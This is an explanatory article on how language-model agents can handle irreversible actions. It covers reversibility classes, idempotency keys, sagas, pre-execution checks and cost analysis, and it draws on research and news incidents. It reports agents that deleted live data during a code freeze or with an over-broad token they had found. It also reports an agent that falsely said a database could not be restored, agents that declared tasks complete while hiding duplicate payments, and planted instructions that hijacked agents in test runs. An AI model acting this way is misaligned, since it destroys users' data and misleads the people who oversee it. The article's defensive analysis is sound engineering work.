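An agent that issues refunds cannot learn by making thousands of bad ones, so recent work on language-model agents relies on tool descriptions. *POLAR* (2026) scores a call by looking for other calls that would reverse it. An exact inverse receives full weight. A reversal with a time limit or other condition counts only while the condition holds, and compensation counts less the more it leaves uncorrected. A call that permanently uses something up or has an external side effect scores zero.

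Waghmare and Sufi sort calls into five classes:

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1: restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2: compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
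| R3: hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4: irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act without approval |

An action is R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent has permission to restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A call that the system does not recognise is R4.

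The classes measure how far an action can be undone, not how much harm it does. A thank-you email is R4 because nobody can recall it, while a mistaken payment that leaves somebody without money for a week may be R2.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that use MCP. They labelled 333 as R0 and 115 of the other 203 as R4. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 that received a rating, 75 kept their class and 67 moved to a higher one. Only one of the 31 tools labelled R1 stayed there, while 15 moved to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. One reviewer with AI help cannot establish which labels are right, but the disagreement over R1 matters because it is the highest class that lets an agent change things without asking.

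The researchers also applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see where the rules would have paused the agent. Some runs contained planted instructions meant to make the agent do something harmful. In 29 runs, these instructions succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The rules would have paused the agent before that action in all 29, whereas simply requiring confirmation before every change would have done so in 18. The other 11 pauses came from an additional rule that treats opening a web page as a possible way to leak data.

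In 1,209 ordinary runs, the classes would have required 1,904 approvals and the simple rule 1,895. The classes therefore would not have reduced interruptions, although doing so is one reason to use them. The recordings also cannot show whether people would have made the right decisions when asked.

Waghmare and Sufi give criteria that a designer can apply to three common actions:

- Deleting a file is R4 if no copy exists. It becomes R1 if the agent saves a full copy first, confirms that it can write the copy back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the deletion. If only an administrator can restore the file from a backup, it is R3.
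- Sending an email to a customer is R4, even if the agent can later delete the stored message. Saving a draft that nobody else sees can be R1. A correction may reduce the harm of a mistaken email, but it does not take back what the customer has read.
- Paying a refund cannot be R1, because the shop has no permission to take money out of the customer's account. It would be R2 only if the shop had a reliable way to recover the money at a known cost. If the shop has to ask the customer to send it back, the refund is R3 at best, because recovery depends on her agreement.

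## What should an agent do when it cannot tell whether an action took effect?

The shop can ask a customer to send back a mistaken refund only if it knows that it paid one. Suppose the refund agent asks the payment service to pay $500 and hears nothing for 30 seconds. Its tool then returns a timeout, an error which means only that no reply arrived in time. Several things could have happened:

- The network lost the request, so the service never saw it.
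- The service received the request but crashed before paying.
- The service paid, but the network lost its reply.
- The request is still in a queue, and the service will pay in a few minutes.

After a timeout, the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through. If the request or the work was lost, the agent should send the request again, or the customer gets nothing. But if the service has paid her or is about to, a second request may pay her twice.

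### The two generals problem

Sending more messages cannot remove all of this uncertainty. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains why with a well-known puzzle. Two generals are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

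General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn, but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends a confirmation. B knows that A is waiting for the confirmation, so B will not attack without knowing that it arrived. A then has to send another message to confirm receipt, and so on.

The proof that no number of messages is enough works by induction. If no message arrives, B does not know about the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Now suppose that k delivered messages are not enough but k + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other one must attack even if the message does not arrive. So k messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption. *Common knowledge revisited* states as a theorem that under any correct protocol, neither general ever attacks,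 even if every message gets through.

The result rules out a guarantee that two parties on an unreliable channel will act together or not at all, but it does not prevent the payment service from paying a refund exactly once. The service can pay without knowing whether the agent will receive confirmation, and the agent can keep asking until it does. Their records may disagree for a while, which would be fatal for the generals but only delays the shop's bookkeeping. The agent needs a way to ask again that cannot cause another payment.

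### Retrying without paying twice

An idempotency key lets an agent safely repeat a payment request when it cannot tell whether the first one took effect. The key is a unique label that the agent attaches to the request and reuses each time it repeats that request. The service stores the key with the result of the payment. If the key arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again.

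| What happens | Retry with a new identifier | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests a $500 refund | Sends identifier A | Sends key A |
| The service pays, but the network loses the reply | $500 paid | $500 paid |
| The agent times out and tries again | Sends identifier B | Sends key A |
| The service looks up the label | B is new, so it pays again | A is known, so it returns the first result |
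| Total paid | $1,000 | $500 |

Engineers distinguish three guarantees that a system can give:

- **At-most-once execution.** The agent sends the request once and never retries. The customer cannot receive two refunds, but she may receive none.
- **At-least-once execution.** The agent retries until it gets a reply. The customer will eventually get her refund, but she may get several.
- **Effectively-once execution.** The agent retries until it gets a reply, and the service ignores repeats. The request may arrive several times, but it has only one effect. Many authors call this "exactly-once".

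Suppose the network loses 1% of requests and 1% of replies. An agent that never retries leaves 1% of customers unpaid. One that retries without a key pays at least twice in 1% of cases, so the shop overpays by about $5 per refund on average. An agent that retries with a key avoids both errors.

Some operations need no key because they are already idempotent. A robot can safely receive the command "set the valve to 40% open" twice, but not "open the valve 10% further". With physical equipment, the agent can often also measure the result. For example, if a spacecraft's engine does not confirm that it has started, the controller can check for thrust before repeating the command.

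### Writing down the intention first

A key helps after a crash only if the agent can still find it. The agent therefore needs a durable log, a record that survives the crash, and has to write to it in the right order:

1. Write down the order number, the amount and a new key, and mark the order "refund in progress".
2. Send the request with that key.
3. When the reply arrives, write down the result.

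This solves the problem remaining from the version check described earlier, where a crash leaves an order marked "refund in progress". The restarted agent cannot tell whether it already sent the request, but it can safely send it again with the key from the log. If the agent wrote to the log only after paying, a crash in between could leave a paid refund with no log entry.

The program also has to choose the key well. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the action itself:

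k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A hash function turns its inputs into a short code, and the same inputs always give the same code. The payload is the content of the request, and the timestamp bucket is the time period in which the request falls. An identical request in a later period therefore counts as a new one.

Each of these inputs can let the refund agent issue a duplicate refund. If the buckets are ten minutes long and the agent retries after 30 seconds, one retry in twenty falls into the next bucket and gets a new key. The key also changes if the payload includes a note to the customer and the model rewords it. The returns agent has a different agent_id, so its refund for the same parcel would also go through. A key built from the order number and the damage claim number avoids these problems because it identifies the intended refund rather than one attempt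 to make it.

### Checking before retrying

If the service does not accept keys, the agent can check whether the payment exists and retry only if it does not. This works when the network has lost the request or the reply. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that the method can fail when the request is still in progress.

An agent that guarantees a refund within ten minutes, even if its first request is lost, can cause the refund to be paid twice. When the request is lost, the agent must send another within that time. If the first request is only slow and takes eleven minutes, the agent sees the same timeout and no payment during the first ten, so it also sends another, and the service pays both. Waiting longer solves the problem only if the service has a known maximum processing time.

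Li also tested how nine recent models behave as agents on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. A hidden log recorded every effect, so a duplicate counted even if the agent later corrected it. When a service had acted but its reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying and caused duplicates in only 0.5% of runs. They caused duplicates in 56% of runs when the request was still in progress, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice, because the agent saw an ordinary success and had no reason to check.

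Li then changed the services so that every operation that needed a key accepted one. These are the shares of runs with a duplicate for four of the models, one of them weaker:

| Fault | Few operations accept keys | All accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after the service acted | 9% | 4% |
| Server error after the service acted | 21% | 6% |
| Timeout while the request is in progress | 61% | 9% |
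| Timeout halfway through a batch | 25% | 0% |
| Network delivers the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents attached a key in 98% of these runs without any help. They retried a request that was still in progress with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the original request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

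Waiting was a good substitute for keys only when the delay was short and known. When requests took 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking got the right result in 99% of runs. When they took anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited an hour got the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run lasted 50 simulated minutes. With keys attached automatically, 94% of runs got the right result, and the average run lasted a minute and a half.

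Other safeguards made results worse. Many software libraries automatically repeat a failed request without telling the model. In Li's tests, these retries lowered the share of runs with the right result from 72% to 50%. Another program checked whether the action had taken effect before allowing a retry, and told the model about the check. One of the strongest models, GPT-6 Sol, then asked the human operator for help less often and relied on the check, which could not detect requests still in progress. Its rate of duplicate actions in such cases rose from 50% to 71%.

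Agents caused duplicates in 13% of runs where they had no way to check whether an action took effect, compared with about 30% where the operation had no key but could be looked up. The rate was lower when they couldn't check because the strongest models usually asked the operator. This suggests that if the refund agent has neither a key nor a reliable way to check, it should stop and report the payment as uncertain. Most agents did not report duplicates, and in 90% of the runs that contained one, the agent declared the task complete. Agents also showed no sign of taking more care with irreversible actions. They repeated these without checking in 9.6% of cases, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions, a difference that could be due to chance.

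The faults were deliberate, so these figures do not measure how often duplicates occur in ordinary work. The instructions also asked for every action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, six of the models caused duplicates in 22% of the runs where a check could have prevented them, compared with 12% when it was included.

### Sagas: compensating for a half-finished task

An idempotency key makes a single request safe to repeat, but many tasks consist of several requests, and one may fail permanently after earlier ones have succeeded. A database can treat a short task as a transaction, which either happens completely or not at all, usually by locking everything the task uses until it ends. If a task takes hours, those locks would block everyone else who needs the same data.

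Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a task into a series of short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ. Each Tᵢ has a compensating transaction Cᵢ that offsets its effect. They call the whole series a saga. The system guarantees that one of two things happens:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Either every step succeeds, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Suppose the shop decides to send a replacement instead of a refund. It reserves the item, books a courier and then tries to charge the customer for a more expensive model. If her card is declined, the shop cancels the courier and then releases the item.

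Compensation has to start from the current state, because restoring an old copy could erase later changes, as it did with the shared file in the previous section. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a saga reserves a seat on a flight. Say this raises the number of reservations from 40 to 41, and another customer then raises it to 42. To cancel the saga's reservation, the system subtracts one from 42 instead of writing back the original 40.

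The system can also recover forwards by completing the missing steps. For this it needs save-points, which record how far the program had got. If the system crashes after T₂ and the saga's last save-point was after T₁, it runs C₂ to compensate for T₂, then runs T₂ again and continues with T₃. The code for the remaining steps and compensations must also survive the crash, so Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest storing it in the database.

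Each step of a saga takes effect as soon as it finishes, so other activities can see results that the system later reverses. If the shop reserves its last replacement item and releases it an hour later, another customer may already have read "out of stock" and bought elsewhere. If the shop charges a customer's card twice, she may overdraw her account before the compensating refund arrives.

Compensation can fail too. The courier's cancellation service may also time out, leaving the shop unsure whether the cancellation took effect, so cancellations need keys and log entries just as the original steps do. If the courier has already left, retrying won't help and a person has to deal with the parcel.

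Some steps have no compensation, and it is safest to put such a step last. Garcia-Molina and Salem note that the final transaction needs no compensation if the saga ends with it, since nothing after it can fail. For a returned parcel, the shop should record the return and update its stock before it pays the refund. If the payment times out, the agent must find out whether the refund went through before it compensates for the earlier steps. Otherwise it might reverse the return after the customer has received her refund.

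### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. One agent books flights, another hotels and another trains, and every booking has a matching cancellation. The system keeps three kinds of records outside the models: the bookings, a log of each operation with its inputs, results and reasons, and a graph of which operations depend on which. If a booking fails, the system uses the graph to decide what to cancel. It replans only the affected part, and the user approves the new plan before the agents book again.

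Chang and Geng use separate agents to check the work because they do not trust a model to find its own mistakes. They keep each checking agent's input short so that the agent does not lose track of the constraints.

The March 2025 tests used four scheduling problems from the researchers' own benchmark. In one, a family has to collect relatives from the airport and cook in time for dinner at six. After a three-hour flight delay, Claude 3.7 produced a new plan that left the oven unattended and moved dinner to half past six, although the instructions ruled out both. In another, wedding guests face a traffic jam at one o'clock. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver set off for the airport just after one, although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40.

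A log of completed actions is meant to prevent this second kind of mistake, because the planner has to start from what has already happened. SagaLLM also recalculates only the rest of a journey:

new travel time = time already travelled + M × time remaining

M is the factor by which traffic slows down. If travel times triple ten minutes into a 40-minute drive, the whole drive takes 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes.

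These tests are weak evidence for SagaLLM. Chang and Geng discuss individual plans and give no success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic jam correctly, but they also call the plan from OpenAI's o1 feasible, and that plan got everyone to the wedding twenty minutes early. More importantly, the test problems involved changing a timetable. No agent had to cancel a real booking, pay a cancellation fee or handle a failed cancellation, so the tests did not cover the hardest part of a saga.

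### When a restarted agent writes a different request

Retries are safe only if the repeated request is recognisably the same. An ordinary program can read its log and send an identical request, but a language model writes the request anew and may word it differently. This can happen even at settings meant to remove randomness, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the model's output.

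*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters when a framework, the software on which developers build agents, returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint. The rewind can remove a payment from the agent's context without reversing the payment. If the agent then repeats a $500 payment with a new identifier, the bank treats it as a new transaction, and the recipient gets $1,000. A rewind can also restore a single-use approval that the agent has already used, so the service that accepts the approval has to keep its own record of use rather than rely on the agent's memory.

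A survey of 12 agent frameworks found reports of repeated tool calls or similar problems in all of them. None enforced exactly-once execution of tool calls. The survey draws largely on bug reports, documentation and forum posts, so it shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

They also ran an experiment with simulated services, using the coding agent Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B. The agent produced a duplicate in all ten runs in which it returned to a checkpoint, and in none of the ten runs without a restore. In Li's tests, by contrast, agents almost never changed a key between attempts, probably because the key was still in their prompt. Restoring a checkpoint from before the payment removes the key from the prompt. A program should therefore create the key and store it where a restore cannot erase it.

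ACRFence, the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, sits between the agent and its tools and keeps its own log of irreversible calls. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log:

- If the call has the same intention as a logged one and differs only in details such as an identifier or a time, ACRFence returns the recorded result without running the call again.
- If the intention differs, for instance because the recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks the call and displays the earlier one. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch.
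- If the call would reuse an approval, ACRFence warns the agent beforehand.

Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the language model it uses to compare actions can make mistakes. Suppose a customer is owed $500 for each of two damaged orders. If the model mistakes the second refund for a repeat of the first, the agent receives the first refund's confirmation and the customer never gets the second payment. A key based on the order number would distinguish the refunds without a language model, so the comparison is most useful for actions that have no such number.

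Restoring an agent and starting a new branch does not reverse what happened in the old one. If the restored agent decides that the right refund was $450, allowing that refund call would bring the total to $950. The agent can see from the log that the shop has already paid $500, but the customer still has the extra $50.

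## Why check an irreversible action beforehand instead of correcting it afterwards?

The shop can tolerate an overpayment of $50. It can ask for the money back or write it off, and preventing every such mistake might cost more than the mistakes do. Most work relies on correcting mistakes afterwards. For example, a coding agent runs its program, sees an error message and rewrites the faulty line, and it doesn't matter that the first version was wrong.

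Correcting an action afterwards works only if somebody notices the error and can repair it before it does much harm. An irreversible action can't be repaired, so noticing the error sooner doesn't recover what was lost. With better monitoring, a shop might learn within a second that it had paid the wrong person, but the money would still be gone. Preventing the loss requires catching the error before the action takes effect.

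Irreversibility alone does not mean that an action needs a check. An agent cannot unsend a thank-you email, but a spelling mistake in one does almost no damage. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often errors occur, how much damage they do and how good the check is.

### What a check costs and saves

Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 actions in a day, and 1% of them are wrong. Twenty of the actions are irreversible, and an error in one of these costs $50,000. An error in any of the other 980 costs $10 to put right. A check costs $2 and catches 90% of errors. It also wrongly blocks 3% of good actions, at a cost of $20 each in delay and extra work. On average, the day then looks like this:

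| | 20 irreversible actions | 980 other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from errors without checks | $10,000 | $98 |
| Loss that checks prevent | $9,000 | $88 |
| Cost of running the checks | $40 | $1,960 |
| Cost of wrongly blocked actions | $12 | $582 |
| Net effect of checking | saves $8,948 | loses $2,454 |

Checking the other 980 actions would not be worthwhile, because even a perfect check would cost $1,960 and save at most $98.

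The same calculation works for a single action. If p is the chance that the action is wrong, c the share of errors the check catches and L the loss from an error, the check is worthwhile when

p × c × L > k + (1 − p) × f × B

where k is the cost of running the check, f the share of good actions it wrongly blocks and B the cost of each wrong block. With the figures above, the right-hand side is about $2.59, so a check pays for itself whenever an error would cost more than about $288. A $500 refund would qualify if 1% of refunds were wrong. For an action with $50,000 at stake, the check would pay even if only one action in 17,000 were wrong.

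The benefit of checking is easy to overlook because on 82% of days none of the twenty irreversible actions is wrong, and the checks seem to have wasted about $52. Someone who judged the checks by the past week might well switch them off.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's designer knows which twenty actions are irreversible. Leaving one unchecked because it looks harmless loses about $447 a day on average. If the designer overlooked six or more of the twenty, checking all 1,000 actions would be cheaper. As noted earlier, a reviewer moved most "restorable" tools to a less reversible class, which suggests that such mistakes are common.

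### The value of waiting for information

A check lets an agent learn something before committing to an action. Economists have studied the value of learning before irreversible decisions, such as whether to build on wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher showed that leaving the land alone has an extra value if its owner may later learn what it is worth. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that people who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

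An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis calls this extra value quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and there is an opportunity to learn more.

Suppose the shop can delete an old archive of customer messages and save $1,000 in storage costs. There is a 10% chance of a legal claim for which it would need the archive, and losing the archive would then cost $8,000. In a month, the shop will know whether there is a claim. Compared with keeping the archive for good, it has two options:

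- Delete now. This is worth 1,000 − 0.1 × 8,000 = $200 on average.
- Wait a month, at a storage cost of $50. If there is no claim, the shop deletes the archive and saves $950. If there is one, it keeps the archive and saves nothing. The average is 0.9 × 950 = $855.

Deleting the archive now has a positive average value, so someone who considered only that average would delete it. They would give up the extra $655 that the shop could gain on average by waiting to learn more before deciding. If the shop waited but learned nothing, deleting the archive would be worth only $150, so the information itself is worth $705.

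Waiting is worthwhile here because the deletion is irreversible. If the shop could restore the archive for $20, deleting it now and restoring it only if a claim arrived would be worth $903 on average, more than waiting.

Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the corresponding rule for investment. An investor should go ahead only when waiting would cost more than the expected value of the information it would bring. In the archive example, the month's delay would have to cost more than about $778 to justify going ahead.

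An agent can often get the information it needs quickly. Rereading a record, for instance, takes a second. It can also sometimes learn by acting on a small scale. An agent that has to email 10,000 customers could send 50 messages first, and the replies might reveal a mistake that waiting would not. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions of option value theory need changing when the choice is a matter of degree instead of all or nothing.

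### Three deletions

In three widely reported incidents, coding agents deleted data before anybody could intervene. These incidents are useful for seeing which barriers were missing, but not for estimating how often agents make such mistakes, because they made the news for their dramatic damage.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, whose agent builds software from plain-language instructions. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his project's database. Tianzhou (2026), in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, writes that the agent ran the command `npm run db:push` after some queries returned nothing, and that this removed every table. According to Prisma, a database software company, "push" commands change a database to match the structure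 described in a program's code and are meant for use during development. Tianzhou's article appeared on a database company's blog more than a year after the deletion, and the reports in The Register and Fortune do not name the command.

The code freeze was an instruction to the model, and nothing in the software enforced it. As Fortune reported, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working on the development version had been able to delete data from the live database. Replit then began to separate the development version from the live database automatically.

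The agent told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible. He later found that the restore function worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). A Replit spokesperson confirmed in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) that saved checkpoints had reversed the deletion. But the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an incident entry with AI-generated text, describes the loss as permanent.

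Accounts also differ on how serious the incident was. The Stack doubts that a quickly built test project counts as "production" and notes that Lemkin did not publish the full sequence of prompts. The usual figures for the loss, records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, come from the agent's own message, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

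On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental companies use to manage bookings. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor, was working in a staging environment, a separate version of the software for testing. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent met a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. That volume held the live database. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request, and according to Crane the deletion took nine seconds.

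Several safeguards were missing. The agent had found an access token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file. Crane had created it for managing web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but a request sent directly by a program took effect at once and had no undo. Railway has since applied the delay to direct requests too.

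At first, Crane could restore only a three-month-old backup. Railway then recovered the lost data from its off-site disaster backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April post confirming the recovery. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the most recent months of data, which fits Crane's first post but not the later one.

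Crane and Railway also disagree about the causes. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks or environments and that the backups disappeared along with the volume. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, though the website did not make that option clear, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Both agree that this token had full access.

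**The alleged loss of 48,000 files, September 2026.** The third case rests on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. A developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make eleven repairs to software for analysing stock options. For the last repair, the agent had to rebuild a test copy of the files. The old copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, here the developer's live files.

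The agent wrote its own Python script to delete the old copy. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the script was meant to avoid following symbolic links but did not guard against junctions, a similar kind of pointer. Nothing confined the script to the test folder. In 103 seconds it removed 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the test copy and 48,218 were live.

None of the reports describes a successful recovery. The script had also deleted the stored contents and history in the local Git repository, and the developer had no remote copy. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* reports that Claude Code's built-in undo function covers changes made with its file-editing tools but not deletions by shell commands. It presents the loss as the developer's claim, whereas Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026)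 presents it as fact.

All three deletions were too fast for anyone to stop by watching. The Python script removed about 540 files a second, so a developer who noticed the mistake after ten seconds would already have lost thousands. A check before each deletion could have been simple, although the right check is easier to identify after an accident than before one. At PocketOS, it could have been to look up which service was using the volume. In the September case, a trial run that only listed the files would have shown about 48,000 more than intended.

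The first two incidents are less clear examples of irreversible actions because the data was recovered. But PocketOS's customers spent the Saturday after the deletion without records of the people arriving to collect cars, and the later recovery did not undo that disruption.

### Why a "confession" is not evidence of cause

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of verifying and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as an admission. The Replit agent similarly wrote that it had "panicked".

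A language model writes an apology like this the way it writes any other text, by continuing the conversation. By then the conversation contained a deletion and an angry question about it, so an apology was likely whatever the cause of the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* likewise cautions that the model generates text from patterns and the conversation so far, without truly understanding the consequences of its actions.

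Some of the Replit agent's claims about the deletion can be checked. It wrote that it had destroyed months of work, but The Register quotes Lemkin as saying, a day before he reported the deletion, that he was three and a half days into his latest project. The agent's claim that nobody could restore the database was also false. There is therefore little reason to trust its claim that it panicked, which nobody can check in a log.

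A confession can still contain correct statements, such as the command the agent ran or the rules in its prompt, because the model can copy these from its context, but the logs are a better source for them. To find the cause, an investigator could run the same task many times, with and without the stored token or the empty query results, and count the deletions. None of these accounts describes such a test. The missing barriers are clear without such a test, because a valid token and a delete command that took effect immediately would have been dangerous whatever led the agent to use them.

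### When waiting does the damage

A check takes time, and according to the OECD text, holding back can also do irreversible harm. If an intruder is copying customer records and an agent waits an hour for permission to disconnect the server, nobody can get back the records copied in that hour.

In the example of 1,000 actions, checking an irreversible action is worth about $447 on average, so the check should go ahead only if the delay costs less than that. A one-second check usually will, but one that waits overnight for an employee may not. Sometimes the agent can first take a reversible step that limits the damage, such as suspending an account instead of deleting it. If no such step exists, the designer has to compare the harm from acting wrongly with the harm from acting late.

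### Checks that miss the error

Checking beforehand can also fail. In April 2022, a script at the software company Atlassian deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes because its list of sites was wrong. People had written and reviewed the script. According to Atlassian, the reviewers examined which function the script called and how, but did not verify the list.

Even a poor check can be worthwhile if an error would do enough harm. For the twenty irreversible actions, the check would be worthwhile if it caught just one in every 190 errors. But this holds only if the check doesn't make the agent or its operators less careful. If relying on a check makes errors twice as common, catching half of them brings no benefit. Something similar happened in Li's tests, where GPT-6 Sol relied on a program that checked for earlier effects and caused more duplicates as a result.

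Testing a check can also cause damage. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an agent caused the data loss by testing the safeguards. Engineers should therefore test checks where a failure cannot affect real data.

### Caution that makes an agent useless

An agent that never acts does no work, even though it avoids irreversible mistakes. Checking all 980 ordinary actions would wrongly block about 29 of them every day, while checking only the twenty irreversible ones wrongly blocks about three every five days.

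When the stakes are high, a check can be worthwhile even if wrong blocks are expensive. For the twenty actions, the check would remain worthwhile until each wrong block cost about $15,000. A wrong block might cost that much if it made the agent miss an important deadline, for example.

The objection is more serious if irreversible actions are common. As Waghmare and Sufi's recordings showed, sorting actions by reversibility does not by itself reduce interruptions. If half the agent's actions are irreversible but most do little harm, checking all of them would repeat the mistake of checking the 980. The designer should then decide by the likely loss as well as by reversibility. (How to build a check that rarely blocks good actions is the subject of the next section.)

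### Would better backups be cheaper?

For data, delaying deletion is often better than checking each deletion beforehand. Railway's 48-hour delay let anyone with access undo a deletion that would otherwise have been irreversible. A delay doesn't require judging whether a particular deletion is sensible, and it also protects against mistakes by people and ordinary scripts.

But a backup has to be very reliable to replace a check. Suppose a mistaken deletion costs $10 if somebody restores the data and $50,000 if nobody does. With the earlier figures, a check is worthwhile unless the average cost of an error is below $288, so restoration would have to succeed more than 99.4% of the time to make the check unnecessary.

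The three incidents show how restoration can fall short. In the September case, the script deleted both the files and their Git history, which was on the same computer. Even a remote copy might not have been enough. According to Centrum.cz, Git's surviving index listed only 7,221 files, so the repository would have covered a minority of the 48,218 files, unless many of the 48,218 were Git's own internal files. At Replit, a working backup was nearly useless as long as Lemkin believed the agent's claim that there was no backup.

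A backup may also protect against one kind of deletion and not another. A Railway customer who had accidentally erased a database's contents with a command run inside the database asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The reply, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, was that the two cases were very different because the agent at PocketOS had deleted the whole volume. Railway's support told another customer, Subham, that deletions from the command line were immediate and permanent, in an undated exchange titled *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*. That contradicts the policy Abdelwahab describes, unless the exchange took place before the change.

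Where a backup is possible, it is usually best to make the action reversible first and reserve checks for actions that a backup cannot undo, such as sending a payment or an email. Before deleting anything, the agent should also confirm that a recent copy exists somewhere the deletion cannot reach and that somebody can restore it. This confirmation is itself a check before an irreversible action, and it often takes little effort.

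## How should a check before execution work?

Confirming that a backup exists is only one part of a pre-execution check, the test that a proposed action must pass before it can take effect. For the $500 refund, a program outside the language model could run a full check in eight steps:

1. Identify the exact target. The program turns the agent's request into an order number, the card that paid for the order and an amount. For a deletion, it would find the real location of the files, after following any junctions, or the service that uses the storage volume.
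2. Classify the effect. A refund is hard to recover and $500 is at stake, so it gets the full check. An action the program does not recognise goes into the most severe class.
3. Refresh the relevant state. The program reads the order, its payments and any disputes itself. It notes that the order record is at version 7.
4. Test the rules and preconditions. The customer must have a valid claim and no open dispute, and her refunds must not add up to more than she paid.
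5. Preview the result. Here the total refunded would rise from $0 to $500. For a deletion, the preview would list every file that would disappear.
6. Obtain approval for those exact arguments. An employee sees the preview and approves $500 to that card for that order at version 7, within the next 15 minutes.
7. Recheck and commit in one step. The program asks the database to mark the order "refund in progress" only if it is still at version 7. If the database accepts, the program sends the payment with an idempotency key.
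8. Confirm the outcome. The program looks up the payment by its key and records it as paid, failed or uncertain.

Suppose the employee approves the refund at 10:00, and the returns agent refunds the same order at 10:04. When the program tries to commit at 10:06, the record is at version 8, so the database rejects the commit and the check returns to step 3. The employee's decision was correct at 10:00, but acting on it six minutes later would have refunded the customer twice.

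Step 7 closes the gap only for facts in the shop's own database. If the customer opens a dispute at her bank one second before the payment, the order stays at version 7, so only the payment service or the bank can still refuse the refund.

Most actions need fewer steps. A request that only reads a record can pass after step 2, and the shop may decide that a $20 refund does not need an employee.

### What makes a check dependable

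The agent must have no way to act without passing the check. At PocketOS, the agent's direct request bypassed the delay that Railway's website applied to deletions. It is safest to give the payment service's access key to the checking program and never to the agent. Telling the model to use the check is a much weaker safeguard, as the code freeze at Replit showed.

The check's errors also have to be independent of the agent's. Suppose 1% of refund requests are wrong and the check misses 10% of those, whatever the cause. One wrong refund then gets through per 1,000 requests. But if half of the errors come from a faulty record that the check also reads, it misses all of those and 10% of the rest, and the rate rises to about one in 180. This is why the program in the example does its own lookups and ignores the agent's statement that nobody has refunded the order.

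A check also needs a time limit, because the state it read may go out of date and the action may have a deadline. For a robot moving at 2 metres per second, every extra tenth of a second of checking adds 20 centimetres to its stopping distance. If the check doesn't finish in time, the system must take a fallback action rather than treat the missing answer as approval. For a refund, it can hold the payment and tell an employee.

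### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

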